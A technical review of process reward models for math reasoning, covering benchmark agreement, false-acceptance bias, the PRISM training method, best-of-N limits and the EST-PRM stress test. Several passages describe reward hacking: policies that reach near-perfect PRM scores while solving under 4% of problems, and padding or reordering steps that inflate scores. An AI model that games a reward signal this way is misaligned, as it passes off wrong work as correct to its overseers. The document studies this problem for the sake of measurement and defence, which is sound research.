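Higher agreement with step labels does not reliably lead to better selection of answers. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs pick the best of eight solutions and found almost no relation between PRMScore and how often the PRMs picked correct answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.05. Math-Shepherd, which scored 47.0 on PRMBench, picked correct answers slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (74.3% vs. 73.4%). The correlation is imprecise because there were only seven PRMs and their accuracies were all within 2.4 points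 of one another, but it fits the Qwen team's finding that the labels that make a PRM good at predicting answers differ from those that make it good at finding invalid steps.

### Chains from reasoning models

A PRM's agreement with labels may not carry over to a different kind of chain, though early evidence was encouraging. Lightman and colleagues tested their PRM on 224 questions from recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics exams. Choosing among 100 solutions per question, the PRM selected better answers than an outcome reward model or majority voting, and they concluded that a PRM tolerates a modest shift in its inputs.

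Reasoning models, which learn to explore, doubt and backtrack at length before answering, are a larger shift. Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (*Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, 2026) used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM to guide three reasoning models and four models that write ordinary solutions. At each step the model proposed five continuations, and the researchers kept the one that the PRM scored highest. The table compares percentage accuracy from a single unguided attempt with that under guidance.

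| Model | OlympiadBench | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 30 → 36.4 | 66 → 68.8 | 24 → 25.1 |
| Mathstral-7B | 17 → 24.6 | 40 → 54.6 | 11 → 16.2 |
| NuminaMath-7B | 19 → 21.6 | 43 → 52.2 | 10 → 14.7 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 11 → 18.8 | 36 → 48.0 | 11 → 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 24 → 41.5 | 54 → 49.4 | 15 → 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning) | 51 → 48.4 | 74 → 72.8 | 34 → 29.8 |
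| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 47 → 46.1 | 72 → 70.0 | 15 → 14.3 |

With PRM guidance, all 12 results for the ordinary models rose, and eight of the nine for the reasoning models fell. Most of the falls are small enough individually to be sampling noise, so the evidence comes from how consistently the scores fell. The one exception, a 17.5-point gain by the distilled Llama model on OlympiadBench, contradicts the claim by Dontsov and colleagues that PRMs consistently fail to help reasoning models. The gain is also odd, because the model's guided score exceeds the 32% of problems it solved within four unguided attempts. No other guided score exceeds its four-attempt figure, so this result needs replication before it can count as evidence for or against the claim.

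Limited room for improvement may explain some of the missing gains. Qwen3-8B solved 74% of MATH-500 problems in one attempt and only 75% in four, so choosing among its attempts could hardly help. Limited room does not explain why guidance made results worse.

Dontsov and colleagues propose that the PRM responds to style when it scores reasoning models' text. They first fitted linear models to predict its scores from the activity in each layer. For ordinary solutions, the early layers predicted almost nothing, and the predictions became accurate only in the second half of the network. For reasoning models' solutions, the second layer's activity already explained over 60% of the variation in scores. They then used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into features that each respond to a recognisable pattern, and found 50 features that respond mainly to reasoning models' text.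 Of these, 40 responded to whitespace, punctuation, special characters and other formatting, and only ten to mathematical content.

The prediction from early layers is the better evidence, because early layers usually carry little of a text's meaning. The count of 40 out of 50 is weaker evidence, because the team selected features that distinguish the two kinds of text, which differ in formatting, so formatting features were bound to be common. The study covers a single PRM and did not test how changing only the formatting affects the scores. The team suspects that the cause is the long exploratory style and not reinforcement learning itself, because DeepSeekMath had been through reinforcement learning and still benefited from guidance. Training that encourages such a style would therefore move a policy towards chains that this PRM scores badly.

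### Which way the errors fall

Agreement figures also don't show which mistakes a PRM makes. The table shows the percentage of correct steps that several models accepted on PRMBench, and the percentage of wrong steps they rejected (Song et al.; Agrawal et al.).

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 95.0 | 13.0 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
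| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9 | 58.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |

Most of these models err heavily towards acceptance. GenPRM-7B errs the other way, so the bias is common among PRMs without being universal.

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts 69.3% of the steps that PRMBench labels wrong, but some of those steps are merely redundant. Even if it accepted every redundant or circular step, it would still have to accept about 57% of the remaining errors to reach 69.3% overall. The same PRM does much better on ProcessBench, where it located the first error in 71.0% of flawed GSM8K chains and 54.6% of flawed OlympiadBench chains. It can only locate an error by rejecting the step, so it accepted at most 29% of first errors on GSM8K and 45% on OlympiadBench. The acceptance rate depends strongly on the kind of error, so a developer cannot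 treat one benchmark's figure as a property of the PRM.

The bias has the same direction on both benchmarks. The PRM accepted every step in 85.5% of correct OlympiadBench chains. These chains average 8.7 steps, so the PRM accepts about 98% of correct steps if its mistakes are independent.

Agrawal and colleagues trace the bias to unbalanced training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct but only 14.2% of whole chains are, because a single wrong step makes a chain flawed even if every step before it is correct. PRMs are usually trained on each step separately with cross-entropy loss, which rewards accurate probabilities. If a PRM cannot distinguish correct steps from wrong ones, it minimizes this loss by predicting the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73, for each of them. With a threshold of 0.5, all of those steps are then accepted as correct.

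This can't be the whole explanation for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, because the Qwen team trained it on its own automatically labelled data, where the balance may differ. By the same argument, a simple remedy is to raise the threshold, but that would reject more correct steps as well as more wrong ones. The useful question is therefore whether a PRM can reduce false acceptance without losing as many correct steps as a stricter threshold would.

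### PRISM

PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, replaces separate judgements with comparisons. Each training pair has a correct step and a wrong step that continue the same partial chain, with scores r⁺ and r⁻. The loss is

L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Only the difference matters. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, cross-entropy pushes hard to bring the 0.80 down to zero, whereas this loss only widens the gap.

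PRM800K's existing labels yield about 26,000 pairs. To raise the total to roughly 220,000, the team takes later steps from the same chain and treats them as wrong continuations at an earlier point. Such a step may be true but premature, so the PRM also learns to penalise steps for coming too early. Training starts with pairs that the current model separates easily and moves to pairs it barely separates. The team discards any pair in which the model scores the wrong step higher, because such pairs make training unstable, although they are also the clearest cases of the bias that PRISM is meant to correct.

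Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with PRISM reduced false acceptance on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1% but raised false rejection from 4.3% to 12.7%. The PRMScore rose from 65.5 to 68.0. Both the new loss and the extra pairs contributed to the drop in false acceptance. The extra pairs with the usual loss reduced it only to 67.0%, and the new loss on 12,000 pairs reduced it to 61.1%. Agrawal and colleagues also report a better trade-off between the two kinds of error across thresholds, so greater strictness does not explain the whole change.

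The results by category suggest that part of the improvement is in detecting redundancy. By the last round of training, the score for detecting circular reasoning had risen from 55.0 to 66.0, far more than the score for any other category. The score for contradictions between steps barely changed, from 67.4 to 67.5, and the score for false statements made with unwarranted confidence fell from 78.5 to 75.6. Training a model to reject steps that come too early would plausibly help it most in detecting steps that are out of place.

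The gain disappears on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural. PRISM's final F1 was 0.6 points higher than the original PRM's on GSM8K and lower on the other three sets. On OlympiadBench, PRISM located the first error in 58.5% of flawed chains, up from 54.6%, but accepted only 72.6% of correct chains, down from 85.5%. That is an improvement only if accepting a wrong step is sufficiently worse than rejecting a correct one.

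### A ceiling on best-of-N selection

Agrawal and colleagues argue that false acceptance is much worse, and they support this with a theorem about best-of-N selection. Let p be the chance that the policy writes a correct chain for a given problem. Let α be the chance that the PRM accepts a flawed chain and β the chance that it rejects a correct one. The PRM accepts a random chain with probability

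q = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α,

and by Bayes' rule the share of accepted chains that are correct is p(1 − β)/q. If the selection takes any accepted chain when there is one, its accuracy approaches this share as N grows, because the chance that the PRM accepts none of the chains, (1 − q)^N, shrinks to zero. With no false rejections, β = 0 and the limit is

p/(p + (1 − p)α).

This ceiling is 83% for p = 0.5 and α = 0.2. On a harder problem with p = 0.1 and the same α, it is 36%, and more sampling cannot raise it. If α = 0, every accepted chain is correct, so the ceiling is 100% for any β below 1, and false rejections only increase the number of chains needed.

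The theorem treats the two errors one at a time. When both occur, the limit is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p) × α/(1 − β)),

so false rejections lower the ceiling too. With p = 0.5 and α = 0.2, raising β from 0 to 0.5 brings it down from 83% to 71%. The claim that false rejections merely slow selection holds only for a PRM that never accepts a flawed chain.

The result also assumes conditions that real selection rarely meets. It assumes that the PRM accepts or rejects each whole chain, so all accepted chains tie. With graded scores, selection takes the highest-scoring chain, so accuracy depends on whether the very highest scores go to correct chains. The result also requires that the samples be independent draws from an unchanged policy, that N be large, and that q not be close to zero. Guided search breaks the independence because the scores determine what the policy writes next. *Challenges in Inference-Time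 Scaling with Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search* describes how searches with larger budgets reach unfamiliar partial chains that PRMs wrongly score high, which would make α grow with the budget.

The theorem's α and β also refer to chains, whereas the rates PRISM changed refer to steps. To convert step rates to chain rates, suppose every chain has ten steps, the PRM accepts a chain only if it accepts every step, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. The original PRM accepts 95.4% of correct steps, so it accepts a fully correct chain with probability 0.954¹⁰, or about 62%. Under PRISM, the PRM accepts 87.3% of correct steps, so the probability falls to 0.873¹⁰, or about 26%. For a chain with one wrong step, the false-acceptance rate replaces one of the ten factors. The table assumes that half of the policy's chains are correct and half contain one wrong step.

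| | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Correct chains accepted | 62% | 26% |
| Flawed chains accepted | 45% | 14% |
| Correct choice from 2 chains | 54% | 53% |
| Correct choice from 4 chains | 57% | 57% |
| Correct choice from 8 chains | 58% | 62% |
| Ceiling for large N | 58% | 65% |

PRISM has the higher ceiling but no advantage until there are more than about four chains. With eight chains, it rejects all of them 17% of the time, and the choice is then random. The theorem's simpler formula leaves out false rejections and puts the ceilings at 69% and 88%, which greatly exaggerates the benefit. Real mistakes within a chain are probably correlated, in which case more than 26% of correct chains would pass.

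Agrawal and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided search. Those experiments do not test the theorem, because they select the final answer whose chains have the largest total score. Under that rule, a correct chain with a low score still adds to its answer's total, but adds less.

### False rejections in reinforcement learning

The ceiling on choosing among a policy's chains does not apply to training the policy. If accepted chains in the ten-step example get a reward of 1 and rejected chains get 0, the correct chains' average reward exceeds the flawed chains' by 0.17 under the original PRM and by 0.12 under PRISM. GRPO divides these gaps by the standard deviation of the rewards, which gives about 0.34 and 0.30 for a large group. Both PRMs therefore push the policy towards correct chains on average, and the original PRM pushes slightly harder despite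 its additional false acceptances. On harder problems, the two effects are nearly equal. PRISM also rejects every chain in 17% of groups of eight, and GRPO gives no training signal when all the rewards in a group are equal.

The paper's own argument for training starts from a standard objective that maximises the step score minus a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from a reference policy. In the optimal policy, the odds of a correct step against a wrong one equal their odds under the reference policy multiplied by

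exp((r⁺ − r⁻)/λ).

A wrong step that scores 0.1 too high changes these odds by the same amount as a correct step that scores 0.1 too low. The formula supports PRISM's emphasis on the gap between scores, but it gives no reason to treat false acceptances as the worse error.

It also applies only to steps that continue the same partial chain. PRISM's loss also compares only steps of this kind, so it does not make scores comparable between chains. The general level of the scores does matter in standard GRPO, because it ranks whole chains that may have diverged at the first step.

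A stronger reason to worry about false acceptances is that the policy learns during training to produce the kinds of wrong steps the PRM consistently accepts, so the average false-acceptance rate measured before training no longer applies to the policy's output. *Reward Under Attack* reports policies that learned to earn nearly perfect PRM scores while solving under 4% of problems. Systematic false rejections can also do lasting damage. If a PRM always rejects an unusual but correct method, each update makes that method rarer, and the policy may lose it altogether. Best-of-N doesn't update the policy, so a better PRM could still select the method later.

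Agrawal and colleagues ran one comparison with GRPO, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy with each PRM as the reward. The table gives accuracy after training, in per cent.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as reward | PRISM as reward |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.16 | 42.53 |
| MATH-500 | 14.20 | 15.80 |
| AMC | 3.61 | 9.64 |
| Minerva | 6.25 | 5.88 |
| Olympiad | 5.04 | 4.00 |
| AIME | 0.00 | 0.00 |

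Only the GSM8K difference is clearly larger than sampling error. PRISM's lead on MATH-500 is eight problems, and its lead on AMC would be five if that set has 83 problems, as the percentages suggest. PRISM was slightly behind on Minerva and Olympiad. The comparison gives one figure per reward and no spread across repeated runs, so some of the GSM8K difference could come from chance in training.

The table also has no row for the policy before training. Without those scores, PRISM's 11-point lead on GSM8K could mean that PRISM improved the policy more, or that both rewards made it worse and PRISM did less harm.

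## Changes that leave a solution correct

Benchmarks compare a PRM's scores with labels on a fixed set of chains. High agreement does not show whether the scores respond to correctness or to something that usually comes with it, such as a familiar order of steps. A stress test can separate the two by altering a chain without changing its correctness. If the score changes, it depends on something other than correctness.

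### Invariance

Let x be a problem together with a chain, S(x) the chain score and Y(x) the label, which is 1 for a correct chain and 0 for a flawed one. A change A is label-preserving if Y(A(x)) = Y(x). The score is invariant under that change if

S(A(x)) = S(x).

Almost any edit shifts a language model's output a little, so a usable test needs a tolerance. EST-PRM, the stress test by Shihab and colleagues, counts a chain's score as inflated only if it rises by more than 10%.

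Passing such a test proves little on its own, because a PRM that gave every chain 0.9 would be perfectly invariant but useless as a reward. Invariance is useful only if the PRM also separates correct chains from flawed ones, so a test has to measure both.

Whether a change preserves the label also depends on what the label records. Suppose someone adds a line to the running example that restates a = 6. The final answer stays the same and the other steps remain valid, but the chance of success from that point may change because a model would be continuing from different text. A PRM trained to estimate that chance, as in the *Math-Shepherd* paper, could change its scores slightly and still be accurate. In PRMBench, Song and colleagues count redundant steps as errors. A PRM that was good at finding them would give the restatement a low score, and EST-PRM would record the resulting change in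 the chain score as a departure from invariance.

### Three changes to one chain

Shihab and colleagues use three kinds of change and illustrate them on the sum of a = 2·3 and b = 5 − 1.

| Change | Steps of the correct chain afterwards |
|---|---|
| Added restatements | a = 2·3 = 6; a remark that a now has a value; b = 5 − 1 = 4; a remark that a and b are both known; a + b = 10 |
| Reordering | b = 5 − 1 = 4; a = 2·3 = 6; a + b = 10 |
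| Confidence words | Clearly, a = 2·3 = 6; By definition, b = 5 − 1 = 4; It is immediate that a + b = 10 |

The restatements come from a small set of templates. Each restatement is introduced as a summary and paraphrases what is already established in the chain, so it lengthens the solution without adding new mathematics.

To reorder steps, a program records which step defines each variable and which steps use it. It can swap the first two steps of the example because neither depends on the other, but it cannot move a + b = 10 ahead of either. Within those limits, it reverses the order or moves the step with the highest PRM score to the front or back. Choosing the step by its score adapts the change to the PRM under test, which makes the test harder to pass but means two PRMs may score different versions of the same chain.

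To add confidence words, the program puts one of seven phrases, chosen at random, in front of each step. Shihab and colleagues describe the phrases as meaningless, which is true of "clearly" and "obviously". But "without loss of generality" means that the other cases reduce to this one, and "by a well-known result" means that a theorem exists. Neither is true of 5 − 1 = 4, so a strict labeller could object to the altered step even though its arithmetic is right.

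Reordering has a similar side effect. In the published illustration, the linking words move with their steps, so the altered chain opens with "Independently" and "First" comes after it. A PRM that lowers its score for that chain may be responding to the awkward prose rather than the order of the mathematics.

### The chains and the models

The test uses 1,000 problems: 400 from MATH-500, 400 from GSM8K and 200 from PRMBench. Llama-3-70B-Instruct generated five chains for each problem. In half of the 5,000 chains, the same model then introduced one error near the middle and carried it through to a wrong final answer, keeping the original style. Reviewers read 200 of the corrupted chains and found that 98% matched the tone and formatting of the originals, so a PRM probably could not recognise them by their style.

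A program assigned the label Y by comparing each chain's final answer with the reference answer. The team chose the label in the 2.4% of cases where the program could not extract an answer. After they removed unreadable chains and changes that human checkers had rejected, 4,687 chains remained.

Five PRMs scored every chain before and after each change: Math-Shepherd-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an 8B PRM from the RLHFlow project, a Skywork PRM and a DeepSeek-Math PRM. Each PRM's chain score was the mean of its step scores. As a control, Llama-3-8B-Instruct acted as a critic that read the whole chain and returned 1 if it classified every step as correct and 0 otherwise.

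It is unclear which Skywork model produced the results that Shihab and colleagues report. They name a Skywork PRM with 8 billion parameters, but in Skywork's announcement of that series, the 8-billion-parameter model is a chat model. The Skywork PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and derive from Qwen models.

Three graduate researchers in mathematics or language processing also checked whether the changes preserved correctness. Each read 500 altered chains without knowing the PRM scores or which kind of change had been made.

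| Change | Final answer preserved | Reasoning still valid |
|---|---|---|
| Added restatements | 99.2% | 96.4% |
| Reordering | 94.1% | 88.7% |
| Confidence words | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The three agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They rejected about one reordered chain in nine. Shihab and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the program mishandling dependencies between steps. One likely reason is that the program tracks variables, but a step in a word problem can rely on an earlier one without naming a variable, as in "the remaining apples". Nobody checked the chains outside the sample of 500, so some invalid reorderings probably remain in the results.

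### Two ways for a score to fail

EST-PRM measures how far a change weakens the link between score and correctness. With ρ for the Pearson correlation across all chains, the drop is

Δρ = ρ(score before, label) − ρ(score after, label).

It also measures the inflation rate, the share of chains for which

S(A(x)) > 1.1 × S(x).

Either failure can occur without the other, as four invented chains show.

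| | Before | Every score up by a fifth | One correct chain falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct chain 1 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Correct chain 2 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Flawed chain 1 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Flawed chain 2 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with label | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Inflation rate | | 100% | 0% |

Multiplying all scores by the same positive number doesn't change a correlation, so inflation can reach 100% while the PRM separates correct chains from flawed ones just as well as before. In the last column, no score rises, but the PRM no longer separates one of the correct chains from the flawed ones.

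The two measures also miss a case that matters for training, because they compare a set of chains that all lack the change with a set that all have it. In a GRPO group, one chain may contain restatements while another does not, and the algorithm compares them directly. If restatements raise every score by a fifth, a flawed chain at 0.60 rises to 0.72 and beats a correct chain at 0.70 that has none. The correlation drop in EST-PRM would be zero for this PRM, and the problem would show up only in the inflation rate.

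### Results by model

Each cell in the last three columns gives the drop in correlation, then the inflation rate. Shihab and colleagues give no inflation rates for the critic.

| Model | Correlation before | Added restatements | Reordering | Confidence words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128; 22.4% | 0.152; 32.8% | 0.011; 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089; 47.6% | 0.035; 21.5% | 0.015; 13.9% |
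| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048; 11.8% | 0.115; 30.2% | 0.020; 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093; 38.8% | 0.049; 15.1% | 0.010; 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059; 1.9% | −0.014; 1.4% | 0.002; 2.8% |
| Llama critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Reordering did the most damage to Math-Shepherd and Skywork, and added restatements did the most to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-Math. A developer therefore can't test one PRM and assume that another has the same weakness. These rankings compare changes within each model, though. Restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation more (by 0.128) than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's (by 0.089), although Shihab and colleagues describe the Qwen model as the most exposed to them. Its exposure shows in the inflation rate, with nearly half of its chains gaining more than 10%.

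If half of the chains are correct and the scores in each half follow bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.381 means that a randomly chosen correct chain outscores a randomly chosen flawed one roughly 72% of the time. Reordering lowers Math-Shepherd's correlation to 0.229, which reduces that figure to about 63%. Random scores would give 50%, so reordering removes a large part of the information this PRM's chain score provides for training.

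The starting correlations matter as much as the drops. Even after restatements, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM has a correlation of 0.345, slightly above the critic's 0.340 on untouched chains. The critic's correlation stays nearly constant under every change, but a developer who chose it for its stability would get no more information about correctness than the Qwen PRM provides at its worst. The critic's smaller drops are also not directly comparable with those of a graded score, because the critic can return only two values and so can't register a small shift.

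Restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's mean chain score by 0.027 but raised the scores of 22.4% of its chains by more than 10%. A policy in training can learn which chains benefit, so restatements could still inflate its reward even though they lower the average score.

The confidence words had little effect. On Math-Shepherd they reduced the correlation by 0.011, while neutral filler, added as a control, reduced it by 0.012. Shihab and colleagues nevertheless conclude that confidence words distort the PRMs' calibration, though they report no measurement of calibration. The comparison with filler gives no sign that confident language matters more than other extra text. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's inflation rate of 13.9% might be such a sign, but they report no inflation rate for filler for comparison. *Reward Under Attack* also found that rewording a correct solution barely changed its score.

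Restatements lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation about ten times as much as the filler control did, so the drop is not just an effect of inserting text. For reordering, the team describes a control that puts the steps in unconstrained random order but reports no result for it, so the paper doesn't show whether respecting the dependencies between steps made any difference.

The published margins of error also look too small. Shihab and colleagues report the RLHFlow correlation as 0.100 ± 0.011 and describe this as a 95% confidence interval. For a correlation this close to zero, the standard error is about 1/√4,687, or 0.015, which gives a 95% interval of roughly ± 0.03. The uncertainty could be even larger because the chains come in groups of up to five per problem. The drops of 0.1 or more are probably real, but differences of 0.01 or 0.02 deserve little weight.

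### Why RLHFlow's stability means little

The RLHFlow PRM has the lowest inflation rates in the table, and its correlation rose slightly under two of the three changes. It would seem the most robust of the five to a reader who looked only at the drops.

RLHFlow's correlation started at only 0.100, so it could have dropped by no more than 0.100 even if a change had made its scores completely uninformative. Reordering lowered Math-Shepherd's correlation by more than that, yet left it at more than twice RLHFlow's original value. Shihab and colleagues also note that RLHFlow had little signal to lose.

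Another likely explanation for the low inflation rates is that the RLHFlow PRM's scores were already high. On PRMBench, it accepted nearly all correct steps and most of the wrong ones. If most of its step scores are close to 1, most chain scores have no room to rise by 10%, so the low rates don't show that the PRM resists inflation.

The correlation of 0.100 may understate what this PRM can do. RLHFlow reports on its model card that a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solves 38.4% of MATH problems in one attempt, and 58.1% when the PRM picks the best of 1,024 attempts. A score with almost no relation to correctness could not produce a gain of that size. Majority voting reaches 57.4%, so the PRM adds little on MATH, but on GSM8K it scores 93.0% against 89.7% for voting. These chains came from a different model than those in EST-PRM, and their errors were natural rather than planted. The low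 correlation in EST-PRM could therefore reflect Llama's chains, the planted errors, the mean rule or the software that extracted the scores, as well as the PRM itself.

### What added steps do to a mean

Shihab and colleagues support the results on restatements with a short derivation. Suppose a chain has k steps with mean score r̄, and someone inserts m further steps with mean score r̄_ins. The step scores now add up to k·r̄ + m·r̄_ins, and there are k + m of them, so the new chain score is

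(k·r̄ + m·r̄_ins)/(k + m).

Subtracting r̄ gives the change:

change = m/(k + m) × (r̄_ins − r̄).

Inserting steps raises the chain score exactly when their average score is higher than the chain's. If a three-step chain averages 0.5, adding two restatements that each score 0.9 raises its score by 2/5 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.16, to 0.66. A correct chain that scores 0.60 without restatements would then rank below it.

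Padding raises low scores the most. The same two restatements would lift a three-step chain at 0.8 by only 0.04 and would lower one at 0.95. Flawed chains usually score lower, so padding raises their scores more than those of correct chains. The effect is also stronger in short chains, where m/(k + m) is larger. Shihab and colleagues say this is why restatements lower Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's correlation by 0.108 on GSM8K, compared with 0.089 over the whole test set.

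The derivation assumes that the old steps keep their scores. But each score depends on the text before it, so a line inserted after step 1 can change the scores of steps 2 and 3. If the mean score of the old steps moves from r̄ to r̄_new, the full expression is

change = [k(r̄_new − r̄) + m(r̄_ins − r̄)]/(k + m).

In the example, if the restatements lower the old steps' average score from 0.5 to 0.4, the chain score rises only to 0.60. If they lower it to about 0.23, the chain score does not rise.

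Shihab and colleagues infer from the fall of 0.027 that Math-Shepherd gave the restatements lower scores than the original steps. Under the full expression, the restatements could also have scored well but lowered the scores of the original steps. The paper reports only chain scores, so readers cannot tell which happened.

The formula also doesn't explain why the correlation drops. If all chains had the same length and every restatement scored 0.9, the new score would be a fixed fraction of the old one plus a constant. That transformation leaves a correlation unchanged, so inflation would be widespread with no drop. If restatements scored exactly the chain's mean, no score would change, yet Shihab and colleagues say the formula predicts a drop in correlation when restatements score close to that mean. The correlation can weaken only if restatement scores vary between chains for reasons other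 than correctness, the chains differ in length, or the original steps' scores change. The formula covers neither the cause of the variation in restatement scores nor any change in the original steps' scores.

### What reordering would do if it were noise

Reordering adds no steps, so Shihab and colleagues model its effect on the score as random noise. They write the new score as S′ = S + η, where η has mean zero and is uncorrelated with both the label Y and the old score S.

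A correlation is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Since η has no correlation with Y, the covariance between score and label stays the same. Since η has no correlation with S, the variances add, and the standard deviation of the scores grows from σ_S to √(σ_S² + σ_η²). The label's standard deviation does not change, so

ρ(S′, Y) = ρ(S, Y) × σ_S/√(σ_S² + σ_η²).

Any such noise weakens a positive correlation, and more noise weakens it further.

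The formula gives the amount of noise needed to produce the Math-Shepherd result. Reordering reduced the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229, which is 0.60 of its original value and implies σ_η ≈ 1.33 σ_S. Swapping steps would therefore have to add noise to the chain scores a third larger than the original spread between chains, making the scores about 1.66 times as widely spread as before. This prediction is easy to check, but Shihab and colleagues do not report the spread of the scores before or after the change.

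The scores they report suggest that the changes are not noise. In their plot of Math-Shepherd's score distributions, the corrupted chains' scores drift upwards after reordering, while the correct chains' scores stay roughly the same. They say the formula predicts exactly this. Noise unrelated to correctness would widen both distributions without moving their averages. If only the flawed chains' scores rise, the size of the change depends on whether the chain is correct, so the covariance between score and label falls and the derivation no longer applies.

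An upward drift also explains the drop more simply. If half of the chains are flawed, raising all the flawed chains' scores by about a third of the original spread would lower the correlation from 0.381 to 0.229 without any noise. The average over all chains would rise by half that amount. Math-Shepherd's average did rise, by 0.021, but nobody can tell whether the sizes match without knowing the spread of the scores. The real effect may well combine drift with noise.

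Noise makes a reward less informative, but over many chains it favours neither correct nor flawed ones. A drift that raises the scores of flawed chains, however, consistently rewards the policy for writing them in the favoured order, and averaging over more samples does not remove this effect.

The test's reordering methods further weaken the noise assumption. Two of the three choose which step to move by its PRM score, so the size of the change in score probably depends on the chain's original scores. The limits of the scale also make the change depend on the original score, because a chain that scores near 0 or 1 has little room to move closer to that limit.

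The plot is also hard to reconcile with the table of results. Shihab and colleagues describe the correct and corrupted chains as clearly separated before the change. But with equal numbers of each, a correlation of 0.381 means the two averages are only about 0.8 within-group standard deviations apart, and two bell curves that close together overlap heavily. Either the distributions have an unusual shape or the plot shows chains that are easier to separate than the full set.

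### The mean rule and the 10% threshold

The choice of aggregation rule decides whether restatements can inflate a score at all. Suppose the three-step chain with a mean of 0.5 has step scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and someone inserts two restatements scored 0.9 before its last step. If the old steps keep their scores, the four common rules give these results:

| Aggregation rule | Before | After |
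|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Last score | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Product | 0.084 | 0.068 |

Adding a step can never raise the minimum of the step scores, or their product if each score is between 0 and 1. Under either rule, restatements can therefore raise the chain score only by changing the scores of existing steps.

The test used the mean, but the two best-documented PRMs in it were originally used with other rules. The *Math-Shepherd* paper takes the minimum, and Zhang and colleagues take the product for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. The 47.6% inflation rate therefore describes the Qwen PRM under a rule that its developers did not use when they reported its results. A team that trains with the mean should take the figure seriously, but it is weak evidence about whether padding would raise the reward under the minimum or the product.

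However, those rules do not make the score invariant. In the table, the product falls by 19% even though the restatements are true. A policy trained on the product would learn to leave out harmless remarks and perhaps useful checks. EST-PRM's inflation rate counts only rises, so it would not reflect this drop.

Averaging the step scores may also explain part of the low correlations on untouched chains. Each corrupted chain contains one planted error near the middle, followed by steps consistent with it. About half of the scores in the mean therefore come from steps after the error, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had no training labels. Repeating the test with each PRM's own rule for combining step scores would show how much of the weakness comes from the PRM itself.

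The 10% threshold creates a further distortion because scores have an upper limit. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B outputs a probability between 0 and 1, according to Qwen's model card. A chain that already scores above 1/1.1, or about 0.91, can never count as inflated, since a 10% rise would take it past 1. The limit is lower in practice for restatements. If a chain has three original steps and starts above 0.8, inserting two restatements cannot raise its score by more than 10%, even if both score 1, unless the scores of the original steps also change. With ten original steps and two restatements, the limit falls to about 0.63.

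The threshold is too easy to cross at the bottom of the scale. A rise from 0.05 to 0.06 counts as inflation, although a chain at 0.06 will almost never win a comparison. Because inflation rates depend on where a PRM's scores lie as well as how much they move, two PRMs with the same sensitivity could have very different rates. Shihab and colleagues also do not report separate rates for correct and flawed chains. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 47.6% is a serious problem for training if the inflated chains are mostly flawed, but if correct and flawed chains rise equally, the ranking may not change when all the chains in a group contain similar amounts of padding.

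### From chain scores to step correctness

EST-PRM labels each chain by its final answer. This works well for the corrupted half, where every chain has a known error and a wrong answer. Some of the unaltered chains will have reached the right answer through a wrong step, as Zheng and colleagues found with other models' solutions. EST-PRM labels these chains correct, so a PRM that rightly gives them a lower score because of the wrong step will correlate less with the labels.

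Without labels for each step, the best error detectors lose the most correlation. Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the ProcessBench solutions that have right answers but wrong steps. On average across the four problem sets, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B located the error in 53.9% of these solutions, Math-Shepherd in 13.9%, and the RLHFlow PRM trained on DeepSeek data in 9.7%. (The GSM8K part of that average comes from only seven solutions.) With step labels, the Qwen PRM's lead over the others in correlation might well be larger than in the table of results.

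The restatement results are also compatible with correct step scores. In the case the formula describes, every original step keeps its score and each restatement earns 0.9 for being true, which is sensible if the PRM measures validity. The chain score still rises from 0.50 to 0.66. The fault would then lie entirely in averaging the scores, and even a PRM with perfect step scores would have the same problem whenever a flawed chain contained true but empty remarks.

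Reordering gives more direct evidence about step scores, because the altered chain contains the same steps and its mean can change only if at least one step's score changes. Reordering raised the mean by more than 10% in 32.8% of Math-Shepherd's chains and 21.5% of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's. Invalid reorderings may account for some of these increases but are unlikely to account for most. Step scores from these PRMs therefore depend on a step's position and the steps before it, even when the order does not affect the mathematics.

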